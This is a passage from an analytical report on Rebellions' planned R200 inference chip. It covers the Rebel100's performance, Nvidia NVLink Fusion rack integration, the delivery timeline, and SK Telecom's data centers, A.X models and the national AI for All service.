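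The white paper also lists an "effective" memory bandwidth of 2.7 TB per second. If that applied to the whole package, the 8-bit limit would be 38 tokens per second, well below the measured speed. Tom's Hardware gives a similar figure, 2.6 TB per second, for a single data-moving unit, so the white paper's number may also be for one unit.

The table applies the calculation to two Nvidia GPUs, using Hadidi's figures for Rubin. It does not account for whether the model fits in each chip's memory with room for many users.

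| | Rebel100 | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit calculations per second | 2.05 quadrillion | about 2 quadrillion | 17.5 quadrillion |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Calculations per byte read | about 430 | about 410 | about 910 |
| Ceiling for Llama 3.3 70B, one user | 68 tokens/s | 68 tokens/s | 270 tokens/s |

The Rebel100 has almost the same ratio of computing speed to bandwidth as the H200, and Rebellions designed it for both prefill and decode. Alongside a Rubin GPU, it would make sense to use it for decode, because it has a quarter of Rubin's bandwidth but less than an eighth of its computing speed. To be worth including in a rack in 2028, the R200 will have to offer well over a quarter of Rubin's bandwidth, or be cheap enough and use little enough power for SK Telecom to install several for each GPU.

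### Tests, trials and daily use

Rebellions has lowered its performance claims for the chip. When it first showed the chip in August 2025, Rebellions (2025) advertised "Blackwell-grade performance", a reference to the Nvidia generation that followed the H200. By December, its chief technology officer, Oh Jin-wook, was comparing the chip's absolute performance to the H200's, a comparison the specifications support. He argued that it could still do better than the B200, a Blackwell GPU, once power and price were considered.

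In Rebellions' internal tests in March 2026, the Rebel100 ran a language model slightly faster than the H200 and was up to 1.7 times as power-efficient at equal speed, according to ZDNet Korea's *리벨리온, 차세대 AI칩 '리벨 100'으로 명칭 변경...왜?* (2026). The report does not give the model's name or the number of users. At equal speed, the chips' power ratings, 600 watts for the Rebel100 and 700 for the H200, would make the Rebel100 only 1.17 times as efficient. To reach 1.7 times against an H200 drawing its full 700 watts, the Rebel100 would have to draw about 410 watts. This is possible, because chips often run below their maximum power during decode, but "up to" suggests that 1.7 was the best case.

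In July 2026, Rebellions (2026) announced that it had run SK Telecom's A.X K1 on a single server, the test closest to the R200's intended work. A.X K1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs at least four Rebel100s. Several users at once asked a demonstration service everyday questions, such as which pharmacies would be open at the weekend, and the answers appeared on a map. Rebellions described the server as on a par with high-performance GPU servers but did not publish speeds, the number of users or the name of the GPU. The demonstration shows that the company can divide a large mixture-of-experts model among its chips, but gives little indication of the cost.

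SK Telecom's daily use is better evidence of reliability, though mostly for an older chip. In December 2025 the company began using ATOM-Max, a first-generation Rebellions chip, for part of the call-summary feature in its assistant app A. (pronounced "A-dot"). *리벨리온 AI칩, SKT 서비스 4곳에 확대…하루 1400만건 처리* (권, 2026) reports that by September 2026 four services ran on Rebellions' chips: one-line call summaries, text-to-speech, support for customer-service staff and detection of fraudulent text messages. Together they handle about 14 million tasks and more than 4 billion tokens a day.

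That averages about 46,000 tokens per second but fewer than 300 tokens per task, so these jobs are short and very different from having a trillion-parameter model reason over a long document. The figures also can't show efficiency without the number of chips. SK Telecom already divides work between GPUs and NPUs here, but it does so by service, so each request can stay on one type of chip.

Outside the SK group, Rebellions has supplied samples to Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, Asia Business Daily reported in April. Neither company has published results. In October the science ministry announced a trial of a Rebellions NPU at a Korea Electric Power Corporation substation (Edaily's *한전 변전소에 리벨리온 NPU…'K-Perf' 첫 실전 검증* (2026)). The trial will be the first in which a public body uses K-Perf, a Korean benchmark for AI chips, to decide whether a chip suits its needs. Nearly all the performance figures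 for the Rebel100 come from Rebellions, so a published result would be valuable.

The largest known order came two weeks after the November memorandum. SK Telecom signed a contract for 40 Rebel100 servers, due in its data center in early December, according to 전 (2026) in *[단독] 국산 NPU 상용 시대 열었다...리벨리온, SKT에 '리벨' 칩 서버 40대 공급*. Industry sources put the value in the high 20 billions of won, or around 700 million won per server. The total is close to Rebellions' revenue for 2025. SK Telecom intends to use 70% to 80% of the servers for live services such as A. and the rest for internal projects. Rebellions declined to comment. If the servers perform well under that load, they will give the Rebel100 its first substantial record in commercial use.

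Some of the company's most striking numbers are design targets or sales claims. Park Sung-hyun told Hertz that Rebellions aims for two to three times the efficiency of its competitors. The company advertises racks that use a sixth of the power of Nvidia's systems and cost up to 75% less to buy, but TechRadar's *Korean startup backed by Samsung and Arm launches rack-sized inference monsters* cautions that such figures depend on the workload. Hertz reports that one rack holds 32 Rebel100s and draws 5 to 7 kilowatts. At 600 watts each, the chips alone would draw 19.2 kilowatts, so Hertz's power figure must describe either a lightly loaded rack or a smaller unit, perhaps a single server.

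### The R200

Rebellions wants the R200 to run models of several trillion parameters with low latency for each token. The Rebel100 is a poor fit for models of that size. A model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill 14 Rebel100s and leave almost no room for caches. Those chips would also have to exchange expert data at every layer through each Rebel100's two ordinary PCIe ports. Together, the two ports carry about 128 GB per second each way, compared with 900 GB per second for a current NVLink connection.

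The partners have announced only one technical feature of the R200, the change of network. They have not named the manufacturing process, and there is no public date for a test chip or a finished design.

Park Sung-hyun told Hertz in June 2026 that Rebellions was designing a chip with stacked memory and logic, developed together for efficient inference. Peddie reports in *Rebellions bets on memory-centric AI inference* that the company is working with Samsung and SK hynix on custom HBM. Neither mentions the R200, and either project could be for a later product. Both would raise bandwidth, but custom memory also makes the schedule depend on a second new component.

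박 reported in 2025 that Rebellions had also planned REBEL-IO, a separate chiplet for high-speed communication. A similar chiplet could hold the R200's NVLink circuits, so the company would not have to redesign its computing chiplets around them. It is unknown whether Rebellions will do this.

Samsung makes the Rebel100 and is the obvious candidate to make the R200. In September 2026, its contract-manufacturing division was promoting a 2-nanometer process for AI chips and development times as short as nine months (전 (2026), in *개발기간 9개월로 단축"… 삼성 파운드리, 2나노·DTCO로 AI칩 승부수*). A newer process would reduce power use, but it usually costs more and carries more risk in its early years.

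Rebellions also has to guess what models will look like when the chip arrives. Park Sung-hyun puts the company's bet on transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at about 75%, and says it keeps some room in its chips for other designs. The company must also anticipate changes within transformers, such as A.X K2's compressed cache.

### What a 2028 date requires

A chip such as the R200 typically goes through these steps:

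1. The designers settle the architecture, the manufacturing process, the memory and the interface to other chips.
2. They work out the circuits in detail, simulate them, and send the finished design to the factory. Engineers call this tape-out.
3. The factory produces the first wafers, and a packaging plant joins the chiplets and memory. For an advanced chip, this takes several months.
4. Engineers test the first chips and adapt the software. A serious fault can force them to correct the design and order new wafers.
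5. Rebellions and its suppliers build complete racks, and customers test samples.
6. The factory starts volume production, provided that Rebellions has secured wafers, memory and packaging.
7. SK Telecom installs the racks, checks them under load and moves services onto them.

The Rebel100's schedule gives an idea of how long the later steps take. Rebellions had the chip running at the Hot Chips conference in August 2025, according to ServeTheHome's *Rebellions REBEL-Quad UCIe and 144GB HBM3E Accelerator at Hot Chips 2025* (2025). SK Telecom was testing the first cards by April 2026, about eight months later, and the 40 servers were due in December, 16 months after the conference.

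At the same pace, volume delivery in January 2028 would have required a working R200 in September 2026, and Rebellions has not announced one. Delivery in December 2028 would require working chips by August 2027 and a tape-out around early 2027. If "ready" means only a rack that SK Telecom can test, working chips in the spring of 2028 would be early enough. The second half of 2028 is therefore more realistic than the first.

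The American startup d-Matrix, which is also connecting a chip to NVLink, expects to finish the chip's design by the end of 2026 and have the first rack samples in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to ServerNews' *d-Matrix присоединилась к альянсу NVLink Fusion*. If Rebellions also needs about a year between those steps, it must finish the R200's design by the end of 2027 to have sample racks in late 2028. FuriosaAI, a rival Korean startup, expects samples of its next chip by the first half of 2028, Mujtaba reports.

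Park Sung-hyun describes a two-year design cycle, which would put a working successor to the Rebel100 at around August 2027. Delivery in late 2028 is therefore feasible, but leaves little time for a second attempt if the first chips have a serious fault. The company's record on dates is also mixed. In the 2024 brief, Rebellions expected the earlier chip to be available in June 2025. The chip was up to ten months late if that meant samples for customers, or about a year and a half late if it meant delivery in quantity. A delay of a year and a half from mid-2028 would move the R200 to the end of 2029.

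Nvidia's involvement should shorten the work on the rack. Jesse Clayton, an Nvidia marketing manager, said at the signing event that system integration and a supply chain can add more than a year and over $1 billion after a custom chip is finished, 이 reports. That is more money than Rebellions has ever raised. Park Sung-hyun estimated that matching Nvidia's links, switches and racks would alone take three to four years, according to 안 and colleagues. Both men were promoting the partnership, but even if they exaggerate, a startup of this size could hardly develop a comparable rack on its own by 2028. The savings do not extend to the chip, which Rebellions now has to make work with an interface that another company controls.

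Volume production is a separate difficulty. At a parliamentary forum in September 2026, Kim Joo-young, head of the Korean chip startup HyperAccel, warned that reliably supplying 10,000 cards a month is different from making a prototype. He said companies need automated equipment to test that many cards for defects and speed (권, 2026, *엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"…K-팹리스, NPU 수출 지원 호소*). An order for 40 servers does not yet prove that Rebellions can supply cards at that scale.

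Rebellions also depends on factories that much larger customers want to use. Asia Business Daily's *Applying 4nm Process to HBM4, Wafer Evaluation Underway* reports that Samsung planned to more than triple its HBM output in 2026 and to use a 4-nanometer process for its newest generation, HBM4. Samsung expected demand for that process to rise. Its plans would increase the supply of memory but could make it harder for a small customer to get 4-nanometer wafers. Moving the R200 to 2 nanometers would avoid that competition but expose Rebellions to the uncertainties of a newer process.

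Memory may be harder to secure than wafers. Digital Today reported that the American manufacturer Micron had agreed prices and volumes for all its 2026 HBM before the second quarter of that year. In July, Nvidia and SK Group announced a long-term partnership under which SK hynix will supply Nvidia with memory and develop new generations of it, including HBM (NVIDIA, 2026). SK hynix owns shares in Rebellions, which may help Rebellions get memory, but Nvidia buys far more and would be hard to refuse in a shortage. If the R200 uses HBM and manufacturers keep selling their output a year ahead, Rebellions will have to order memory for 2028 during 2027, possibly before it knows whether the first R200 chips work.

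## How a Rebellions chip would join Nvidia's racks

NVLink Fusion would let Rebellions replace the Rebel100's slow PCIe connections with the network Nvidia built for its own GPUs, and use the racks that go with it.

AI data centers connect their processors through two kinds of network. A scale-up network connects the processors within a rack and lets each read and write the others' memory directly. A scale-out network connects the racks, sending data as messages through network cards and switches, usually over Ethernet or a similar standard called InfiniBand. NVLink is Nvidia's scale-up network. According to figures Nvidia published when it launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, a Blackwell GPU can send 900 GB per second over NVLink and about 100 GB per second over the scale-out network.

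Data centers need both because very fast electrical signals fade within a few meters of copper cable. The backbone of Nvidia's current rack has 5,000 copper cables totaling just over two miles, an average of about 65 centimeters each, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026). Longer connections usually need optical parts, which add cost.

### From one R200 to another

*Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion*, Nvidia's technical presentation from August 2025, describes a design for custom processors. That design implies the route a block of numbers would take from one R200's memory to another R200 in the same rack.

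The request travels from the R200's computing silicon to a bridge chiplet over UCIe, the open standard that already joins the chiplets of the Rebel100. Nvidia supplies the bridge chiplet, and Rebellions would mount it inside the R200's package. The bridge chiplet translates the request into NVLink's format and sends it over the rack's copper cables to an NVLink switch. The switch forwards it to the second R200, where another bridge chiplet turns it back into a UCIe request. The second chip reads its memory, and the data return by the same route, without passing through a CPU or network card.

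Rebellions can choose which parts of its chip can access another chip's memory. The simpler option is to give access only to the DMA engines, which copy blocks of data in the background while the cores calculate. Letting the cores read and write that memory themselves would suit small, frequent exchanges better, but it would affect more of the chip's design.

The connection between the computing silicon and the bridge also has to be fast enough. A UCIe link in the Rebel100 carries 1 TB per second, counting both directions, and the latest NVLink carries 3.6 TB per second. The R200 would need about four UCIe links of the Rebel100's speed, or fewer and faster ones, to use NVLink's full bandwidth.

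Even then, data from another chip would arrive much more slowly than data from the R200's own memory. The Rebel100 reads its memory at 4.8 TB per second, while the latest NVLink delivers 1.8 TB per second in one direction. A well-designed system therefore leaves the model's weights where they are and sends only the much smaller intermediate results.

The switch can also do some of the arithmetic. When several chips have each calculated part of a sum, they can send their parts to the switch, which adds them and returns the total, so the chips don't have to send every part to one another. Nvidia lists this function among those available to custom processors.

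NVLink also needs software. Nvidia's NCCL library finds efficient routes between processors, and programs such as PyTorch and vLLM already use it. The R200 would need its own driver and an adaptation layer for NCCL and the program that manages the network. Without good versions of these, the hardware could be compatible with NVLink but use it poorly.

### The separate link to the CPU

Every group of AI processors also needs a CPU, a general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and prepares and distributes the work. In Nvidia's racks, one CPU serves two GPUs. It connects to them over NVLink-C2C ("chip-to-chip"), a short-range link separate from the switched network. The link is coherent, so the CPU and GPU can share data in memory without either reading an outdated copy. The version in Nvidia's Grace Hopper carries 900 GB per second.

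A custom processor can connect to its CPU through NVLink-C2C or ordinary PCIe. *How XPUs Meet a World-Class AI Factory*, a promotional Nvidia article from August 2026, puts C2C's energy efficiency at up to six times that of PCIe. The CPU link matters less for decode than the links between the R200s, because the weights and caches stay in the R200s' memory.

The partners have not named a CPU for the R200 racks. Nvidia's Vera is an obvious candidate. A CPU from Arm is another, because Rebellions has already combined its chips with an Arm processor and Arm has joined the NVLink Fusion program.

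### What the bandwidth figures count

In NVLink 5, the generation used with Blackwell, each link carries 50 GB per second in each direction, and each GPU has 18 links:

18 links × 50 GB per second × 2 directions = 1,800 GB per second, or 1.8 TB per second.

The rack contains 18 switch chips, each with 72 ports, one for each GPU, so data pass through only one switch between any two GPUs. At 7.2 TB per second each, the switches have a total capacity of 129.6 TB per second, which equals the combined bandwidth of 72 GPUs at 1.8 TB per second each.

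NVLink 6, the generation in the Vera Rubin racks, doubles the speed per processor:

72 processors × 3.6 TB per second ≈ 260 TB per second.

Nvidia advertises this total for custom processors too. The total counts each byte twice, when it leaves one processor and when it reaches another, so at most 130 TB can move between processors each second.

The companies have disclosed neither the R200's link speed nor its NVLink generation. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap shows a new generation about every year and lists 5.4 TB per second for an NVLink 7 bridge chiplet. Since Rebellions probably has to finish the R200's design in 2027, NVLink 6 and NVLink 7 are the most likely choices. NVLink 6 would be safer because Rebellions could test against switches already in use.

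The link speed the R200 needs depends on how quickly it must generate tokens. In the earlier example of eight chips serving 256 users, each chip sent about 330 MB of expert traffic for every round of tokens. At a quarter of NVLink 5's speed, or 225 GB per second one way, this would take 1.5 milliseconds. That is tolerable if each user gets a token every 20 milliseconds, but it would take up more than a third of the interval if tokens came every 4 milliseconds.

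Nvidia estimates that each doubling of NVLink bandwidth multiplies a rack's AI performance by 1.3 to 1.4. By that rule, an R200 with half the usual bandwidth would lose between 23% and 29% of its performance. But this is Nvidia's own estimate for its own GPUs, and the company does not specify a workload.

Nvidia's other comparisons also need careful reading. In a December 2025 post about Amazon's next AI chip, Trainium4, Nvidia credits NVLink with up to three times the inference performance, but it is comparing its own GPUs in groups of 72 and groups of eight, both with NVLink switches. The result is evidence that larger groups perform better, but it doesn't show how NVLink compares with a competitor's network.

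Nvidia does make such a comparison in its August 2026 article, without naming the Ethernet product. It reports that NVLink has a third of the delay between two processors that "off-the-shelf Ethernet" has, and carries ten times as many packets per second. If each transfer had a delay of 2 microseconds on NVLink and 6 on Ethernet (invented figures with Nvidia's ratio), the 120 expert transfers that A.X K2 makes for each token would add 0.24 milliseconds on NVLink and 0.72 on Ethernet. The difference would hardly be noticeable at 50 tokens per second for each user, but at 500 it would take up almost a quarter of the time per token.

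### One rack or two

Reports of the signing give different impressions of what would be connected to what. 이 opens by describing Nvidia's GPUs and Rebellions' NPUs as sharing inference work inside one server rack. ServerNews, in *ИИ-ускорители Rebellions тоже обзаведутся поддержкой NVIDIA NVLink*, reports that SK Telecom would install MGX racks with R200s and Nvidia cards. Hardwareluxx describes the two kinds of chip as communicating through NVLink Fusion, and The Korea Times likewise reports that the program would connect GPUs with NPUs. From these reports, a reader could easily picture GPUs and R200s plugged into the same NVLink switches.

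Nvidia's press release promises less. It says that NVLink will connect the R200s within a rack and that GPU and NPU systems will share rack, power and cooling designs, but two systems can share a design and still occupy separate racks. It also says that MGX lets GPU and NPU systems share rack space, power and cooling, which fits separate systems at least as well as a mixed one.

Nvidia's technical documents mostly suggest that custom processors would sit in separate racks from its GPUs. On its product page in August 2026, Nvidia offered customers custom processors and GPUs "in the same data center" for disaggregated inference. By November, Nvidia had changed the page, which now describes a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack that customers can mix with "XPU-based systems". XPU is Nvidia's word for any custom AI processor. All 72 processor positions in an NVL72 rack already hold GPUs, so the custom processors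 have to go elsewhere.

A customer would probably fill a rack with either Rubin processors or custom chips. The drawings in the 2025 presentation label each processor position "Rubin/XPU", which could also mean that a rack can mix the two, but the post about Trainium4 describes a rack with up to 72 custom chips, all connected to one another.

Nvidia also keeps its own specialized decode chips, called LPUs, in a separate rack. They use technology from the startup Groq. According to Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Nvidia's vice president Ian Buck explained that a rack of 256 LPUs works with an NVL72 rack of GPUs, and that the two exchange intermediate results within each token. Computer Weekly's *Nvidia expands Vera Rubin platform, details Groq integration* (2026) reports that the connection uses a custom version of Spectrum-X, Nvidia's Ethernet technology. If Nvidia can split the work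 on every token across two racks, the Korean partners should be able to hand over a cache once per request in the same way. The comparison is weaker evidence about NVLink, because Groq designed its chips outside Nvidia and may not have planned for NVLink.

A rack that mixes GPUs and custom processors may be technically possible, though neither the press release nor the product page describes the two on the same switches. The NVLink software has layers for both, and Nvidia also offers NVLink-C2C, which connects one of its GPUs directly to another company's chip. The Decoder reports that Nvidia plans to join eight racks of its Rubin Ultra GPUs into one NVLink network with copper and optical connections. Nvidia has announced this only for racks of its own GPUs, but by 2028 an R200 in one rack might also be able to reach a GPU in another over NVLink.

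The most likely arrangement is therefore a row of GPU racks and R200 racks, with NVLink inside each rack and the scale-out network between them. NVLink Fusion would connect the R200s to each other and fit them into Nvidia's rack design, but the cache would travel from GPU to R200 over Ethernet or InfiniBand.

Separate racks would add little delay, since A.X K2's estimated cache for a 32,000-token prompt would take only about 14 milliseconds to move at 100 GB per second. The GPUs and R200s could also use different generations of NVLink, and SK Telecom could adjust the ratio between them by adding racks of one kind. However, the smallest complete system would be large. With full racks of the current size, it would have 72 GPUs and 72 R200s, even if a different ratio would suit the traffic better.

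### What MGX supplies

MGX covers most of what surrounds the processors. The current Nvidia rack built on it has 18 trays for processors and nine for NVLink switches. The design also specifies the frame and rails, the power shelves, the thick metal bars that distribute electricity, and the liquid cooling, which includes pipes, pumps, quick-release couplings and metal plates that sit on the chips. One Vera Rubin rack has 1.3 million components and weighs about 4,000 pounds (1.8 metric tons), according to The Decoder.

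A company that adopts MGX can also use the manufacturers that already build these racks for Nvidia. Jack Luoh of the Taiwanese manufacturer Quanta says in Nvidia's August article that assembly of Vera Rubin systems is almost fully automated, and that most of the investment in this automation could serve custom processors too. The trays have no internal cables or hoses, which Nvidia says cuts the assembly time for a tray from nearly two hours to five minutes. Nvidia also says technicians can remove a tray while the rest of the rack keeps running.

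Rebellions would still have to do part of the work itself. It would need a circuit board that holds the R200s and their CPU, a power supply suited to the chip's sudden changes in demand, and cooling plates that fit the chip's package. If the R200 has power surges like the Rebel100's, adapting the trays would take more than reshaping the cooling plates. Rebellions would also have to test the complete rack with its own software.

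The common design would help SK Telecom plan. A data center's power and cooling take years to arrange, and with MGX the operator can start before it knows which processors will be ready. Vince Hu of the chip designer MediaTek says the program's main value is that customers can install racks with Nvidia GPUs and develop their own processor at a different pace. If the R200 is late, SK Telecom could put more GPUs in the space reserved for it, which lowers the operator's risk but also makes it less dependent on the R200.

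### Does integration really cost a billion dollars?

In the remarks that 이 quotes, Nvidia's Jesse Clayton does not break down the $1 billion and extra year that integration can supposedly add to a custom chip maker's project. In its post about Trainium4, Nvidia gives larger figures, "billions of dollars" and years, for a longer list of work that includes the networks inside and between racks, the trays, cooling, power, management and AI software. That post is about hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, which build on a much larger scale than SK Telecom and Rebellions.

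Amazon's decision to use NVLink makes the claim more believable. Its cloud division, AWS, designs its own CPUs, network cards and AI chips and could afford its own rack program. ServeTheHome, in *NVIDIA NVLink Fusion Tapped for Future AWS Trainium4 Deployments*, found it notable that AWS chose NVLink over developing its own protocol, switches and racks. CC Lee, a hardware manager at Amazon's chip unit, cites faster delivery and access to several suppliers. Amazon also buys many Nvidia racks, so it saves money by using the same rack design for its own chips.

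Clayton's figure is plausible for a rack in the class of the NVL72, with a new network, liquid cooling and suppliers ready for volume production, but a simpler rack can evidently be developed for far less than $1 billion. Rebellions already offers a 32-chip rack, although it has raised less than $1 billion to date and must have spent much of that on chips.

It also overstates what Rebellions would save, because a startup would not normally design every part itself. It could buy Ethernet switches, adopt one of the open standards that compete with NVLink, or pay a server manufacturer to adapt an existing rack. The saving is the difference in cost between NVLink Fusion and the best of these alternatives, and nobody outside the companies knows either cost.

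The cost per chip also depends on volume. If Rebellions did have to spend $1 billion and then sold 1,000 racks with 72 chips each, the cost would be about $14,000 per chip. With 100 racks it would be about $140,000, which no customer would pay. A small chipmaker therefore has a much stronger reason than Amazon to share Nvidia's design, even at a high price.

The one-year figure is harder to test because a company can develop a rack while the factory is making its chip. Even with NVLink Fusion, d-Matrix allows about a year between finishing its chip's design and the first rack samples, though the wait might be longer without Nvidia's program.

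### What an adopter has to take from Nvidia

Nvidia has loosened its conditions since it launched the program. CRN's *Nvidia Reveals Offering To Build Semi-Custom AI Systems With Hyperscalers* (2025) describes only two permitted combinations, a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs or a custom accelerator with Nvidia CPUs. Nvidia's Dion Harris called them "a starting point". A customer could not combine its own CPU with its own accelerator. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* argues that this was a licensing restriction, since the CPU is not essential to the NVLink network.

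It was also unclear what else a customer had to buy. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* presumed that Nvidia's network cards, Ethernet switches and management software were required, but could not confirm it. XPU.pub's *Nvidia GB300 board connects CPU and GPUs with NVLink* (2025) inferred that each of a licensee's links needed an Nvidia chip, such as a GPU or CPU, at one end.

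By August 2025, Nvidia was presenting custom alternatives for the accelerator, the CPU, the network card and the scale-out switch. In a technical article updated that December, Nvidia explicitly allows a custom CPU and a custom accelerator to be used together, with any company's network equipment. AWS plans to do this by combining Trainium4 with its own CPUs and network cards.

| Part of a rack with custom accelerators | May 2025 | Now |
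|---|---|---|
| CPU | Nvidia | Nvidia or custom |
| Network cards and scale-out switches | Nvidia, though it was unclear whether this was compulsory | Any maker |
| Bridge chiplet to NVLink | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| NVLink switch | Nvidia | Nvidia |

A company that wants to use NVLink has to get the bridge chiplet and the switch from Nvidia. ServeTheHome stressed at the launch that Nvidia was not licensing NVLink 5 for other companies to build into their accelerators, and Nvidia's later documents still show custom accelerators connecting through its chiplet. A rack of 72 R200s would need at least 72 of these chiplets, as well as the switches. If Nvidia ran short of chiplets, Rebellions could be unable to deliver even if it had working chips, memory and packaging.

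Because UCIe is an open standard, Rebellions could in principle pair the same computing silicon with a different communication chiplet and sell it to customers who don't use Nvidia's racks. This would require a new package, new tests and probably software changes, but it would be much cheaper than a new chip. Rebellions would have to plan for it now, because the format Nvidia's chiplet uses on top of UCIe is Nvidia's own variation.

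Samsung's contract-manufacturing division, which makes the Rebel100, joined the program in October 2025 and offers design and production of custom processors, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung becomes Nvidia foundry partner as AI chip opportunities grow* (2025). Rebellions would therefore probably not have to change manufacturers to use NVLink.

The other addition is NVHBM, a version of high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia announced in August 2026. It moves the memory controller, the circuit that organizes reading and writing, from the processor into the base of the memory stack. Nvidia says that, compared with standard HBM4E, NVHBM provides up to 30% more bandwidth, uses 15% less memory power and leaves up to 25% more free area on the processor. Amazon will be the first to work with it. A decode chip needs more bandwidth, but NVHBM would also add one more Nvidia design to the R200.

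Nvidia tells adopters that they can take as little or as much of the platform as they want, but neither Nvidia nor Rebellions has published financial terms for the R200. d-Matrix didn't disclose its terms either when it joined the program in September 2026, CNA reported in *Chip startup d-Matrix to use Nvidia chip-linking tech in AI servers*. Outsiders therefore don't know whether Rebellions would pay a license fee, a price per chiplet or a share of its sales, or whether it would have to order a minimum quantity.

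It is also not known whether Nvidia has promised to supply the same generation of chiplets and switches for as long as Rebellions sells the R200. Nvidia plans a new generation of racks about every year and offers NVLink Fusion with each one. Rebellions follows Park Sung-hyun's two-year design cycle, so Nvidia may already be selling a newer network by the time a Rebellions chip reaches customers.

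## SK Telecom's data centers, models and plan to sell tokens

SK Telecom, the first announced customer for the R200, wants to sell the tokens the chip produces. Its chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, calls the combination of its data centers, A.X K2 and AI for All "full-stack" sovereign AI, meaning one company provides every layer of a service, from the machines to the app. SK Telecom listed the same three layers when it applied to join AI for All, according to 서 (2026), in *SKT, 정부 '모두의AI' 사업 참여…2250만 통신 회선 기반 확산*. It also cited the 10 million monthly users of its assistant A. and its 22.5 million mobile lines. The list does not include chips, which SK Telecom buys from Nvidia and from Rebellions, a company it partly owns.

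### Data centers now and planned

In August 2025 SK Telecom opened a cluster of more than 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs in its data center in Gasan, Seoul. It named the cluster Haein, after the temple that houses the wooden printing blocks of the Korean Buddhist canon, ZDNet Korea (2025) reported. Customers rent the GPUs, and SK Telecom's software divides the machines among them. The government rents some of them for companies that develop Korean models. Customers bring their own models and need staff who can run them, so renting out GPUs is a different business from selling tokens.

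SK Telecom says its data centers brought in 136.2 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, almost twice as much as a year earlier but only 3% of the company's revenue. It operates eight data centers and is building more, including in Ulsan and Guro, which will bring the total capacity to 318 megawatts. SK Telecom is moving them into a new subsidiary, SK Horizon, in which the American investor KKR and a Korean consortium will hold 49%.

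The plans for Nvidia GPUs are much larger. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that SK Group would build an "AI factory", a data center devoted to AI, with more than 50,000 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2025). In June 2026, SK Telecom and Nvidia announced a gigawatt-scale AI cloud. SK Group's wider agreement with Nvidia in July gave the cloud's capacity as up to 2 gigawatts.

| Project | Size | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
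| Haein cluster | over 1,000 B200 GPUs | August 2025 | in operation |
| Rebel100 servers | 40 servers | December 2026 | reported contract |
| SK Group AI factory | over 50,000 Nvidia GPUs | first phase by late 2027 | announced plan |
| AI cloud with Vera Rubin systems | up to 2 GW | first site in 2027 | letters of intent |
| R200 systems | undisclosed | 2028 | memorandum |
| Further data centers | 5 GW, later 15 GW | in stages from 2029, full size in 2035 | announced plan |

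These projects probably overlap, so adding their sizes would probably overstate the total. Nobody has disclosed what share of any of them would go to NPUs, but even a small share would require many chips. If an R200 and its share of the cooling used 2 kilowatts (an invented figure), Rebellions would have to deliver about 50,000 chips, or 700 full racks, to fill 5% of a 2-gigawatt site. The first GPU site should open before the first R200 systems arrive, so SK Telecom's AI cloud does not depend on the R200.

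The GPU plans may also fall short of their full size. SK Telecom estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center costs about 70 trillion won, roughly $49 billion. Two gigawatts would cost as much as eight years of the company's total revenue. SK Telecom expects partners, project loans and long-term customer contracts to cover much of the cost. It is looking to global technology companies as major tenants, so much of the new capacity may never run a Korean model.

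### The A.X models

SK Telecom released A.X K1 in December 2025 and called it a "teacher model", meaning developers can use its output to train smaller models (SK Telecom, 2025). A.X K2 followed in July 2026. According to 안 (2026), it has about a third more total parameters, but SK Telecom kept the number used for each token the same to limit the cost of inference.

A.X K2 scored an average of 32.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, A.X K1, on 14 benchmarks. The gain was about 83.9 points on tests of long documents and agent tasks. If those tests are scored from 0 to 100, A.X K1 scored at most about 16 on them, so part of the improvement reflects a very low starting point.

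A.X K2 came first in the science ministry's August 2026 evaluation of four Korean models, scoring 70.6 out of 100, just ahead of Upstage's model with 69.9. The score combined benchmark results with expert and user judgments. 송 reports in *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어* that A.X K2 led on a Korean benchmark but came third on the international index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, where it scored 8.8 out of 25, against 11.9 for Motif Technologies' model.

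The ministry also reported that Korean models had narrowed their gap with the world's best to 16 points on that index, scoring 47 against 63 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. But the 47 was the score of Motif, which the ministry eliminated in the same round. If the ministry converted index scores to points in proportion, A.X K2 scored about 35, 28 points behind Claude Opus 5. It ranks much higher in mathematics, where it shared the highest score, 97.1%, on one ranking based on AIME 2026, an American competition for school students.

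SK Telecom plans a successor with around a trillion parameters, which would be much closer to the models Rebellions is designing the R200 for. It also intends to work more with Rebellions on running A.X models efficiently on NPUs, according to Asia Today's *김태윤 SKT 독파모 담당 “A.X K2, 스스로 실행하는 AI로 고도화*. However, much of the company's everyday traffic doesn't need a chip like the R200. For example, its assistant A. uses a light version of A.X K2 to suggest calendar entries after phone calls and to summarize notes.

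### A free service for the whole country

AI for All is a government project to give every resident free access to an AI service built mainly on Korean models. SK Telecom, KT and the messaging company Kakao each lead a consortium, and all three services are due to start on 15 December 2026. People will be able to use SK Telecom's version, 에이닷올 ("A-dot All"), by ordinary phone call or text message, according to OhmyNews' *전국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI'로 확정... 15일 선보인다*. SK Telecom also wants the service to do tasks for users, such as issuing official certificates or phoning a clinic to ask how long the wait is.

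The project's rules require at least half of the models in each service to meet the government's standard for independently developed Korean AI. At least 30% must be Korean models from other companies, and no more than 20% may be foreign (서, 2026, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*). SK Telecom is testing A.X K2 alongside models from Upstage, Motif and LG, and wants to start without any foreign models.

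For 2026 the government is lending the three consortia 512 B200 GPUs, 256 to the top-ranked applicant and 128 to each of the others. It has not published the ranking. It plans to contribute to running costs from 2027.

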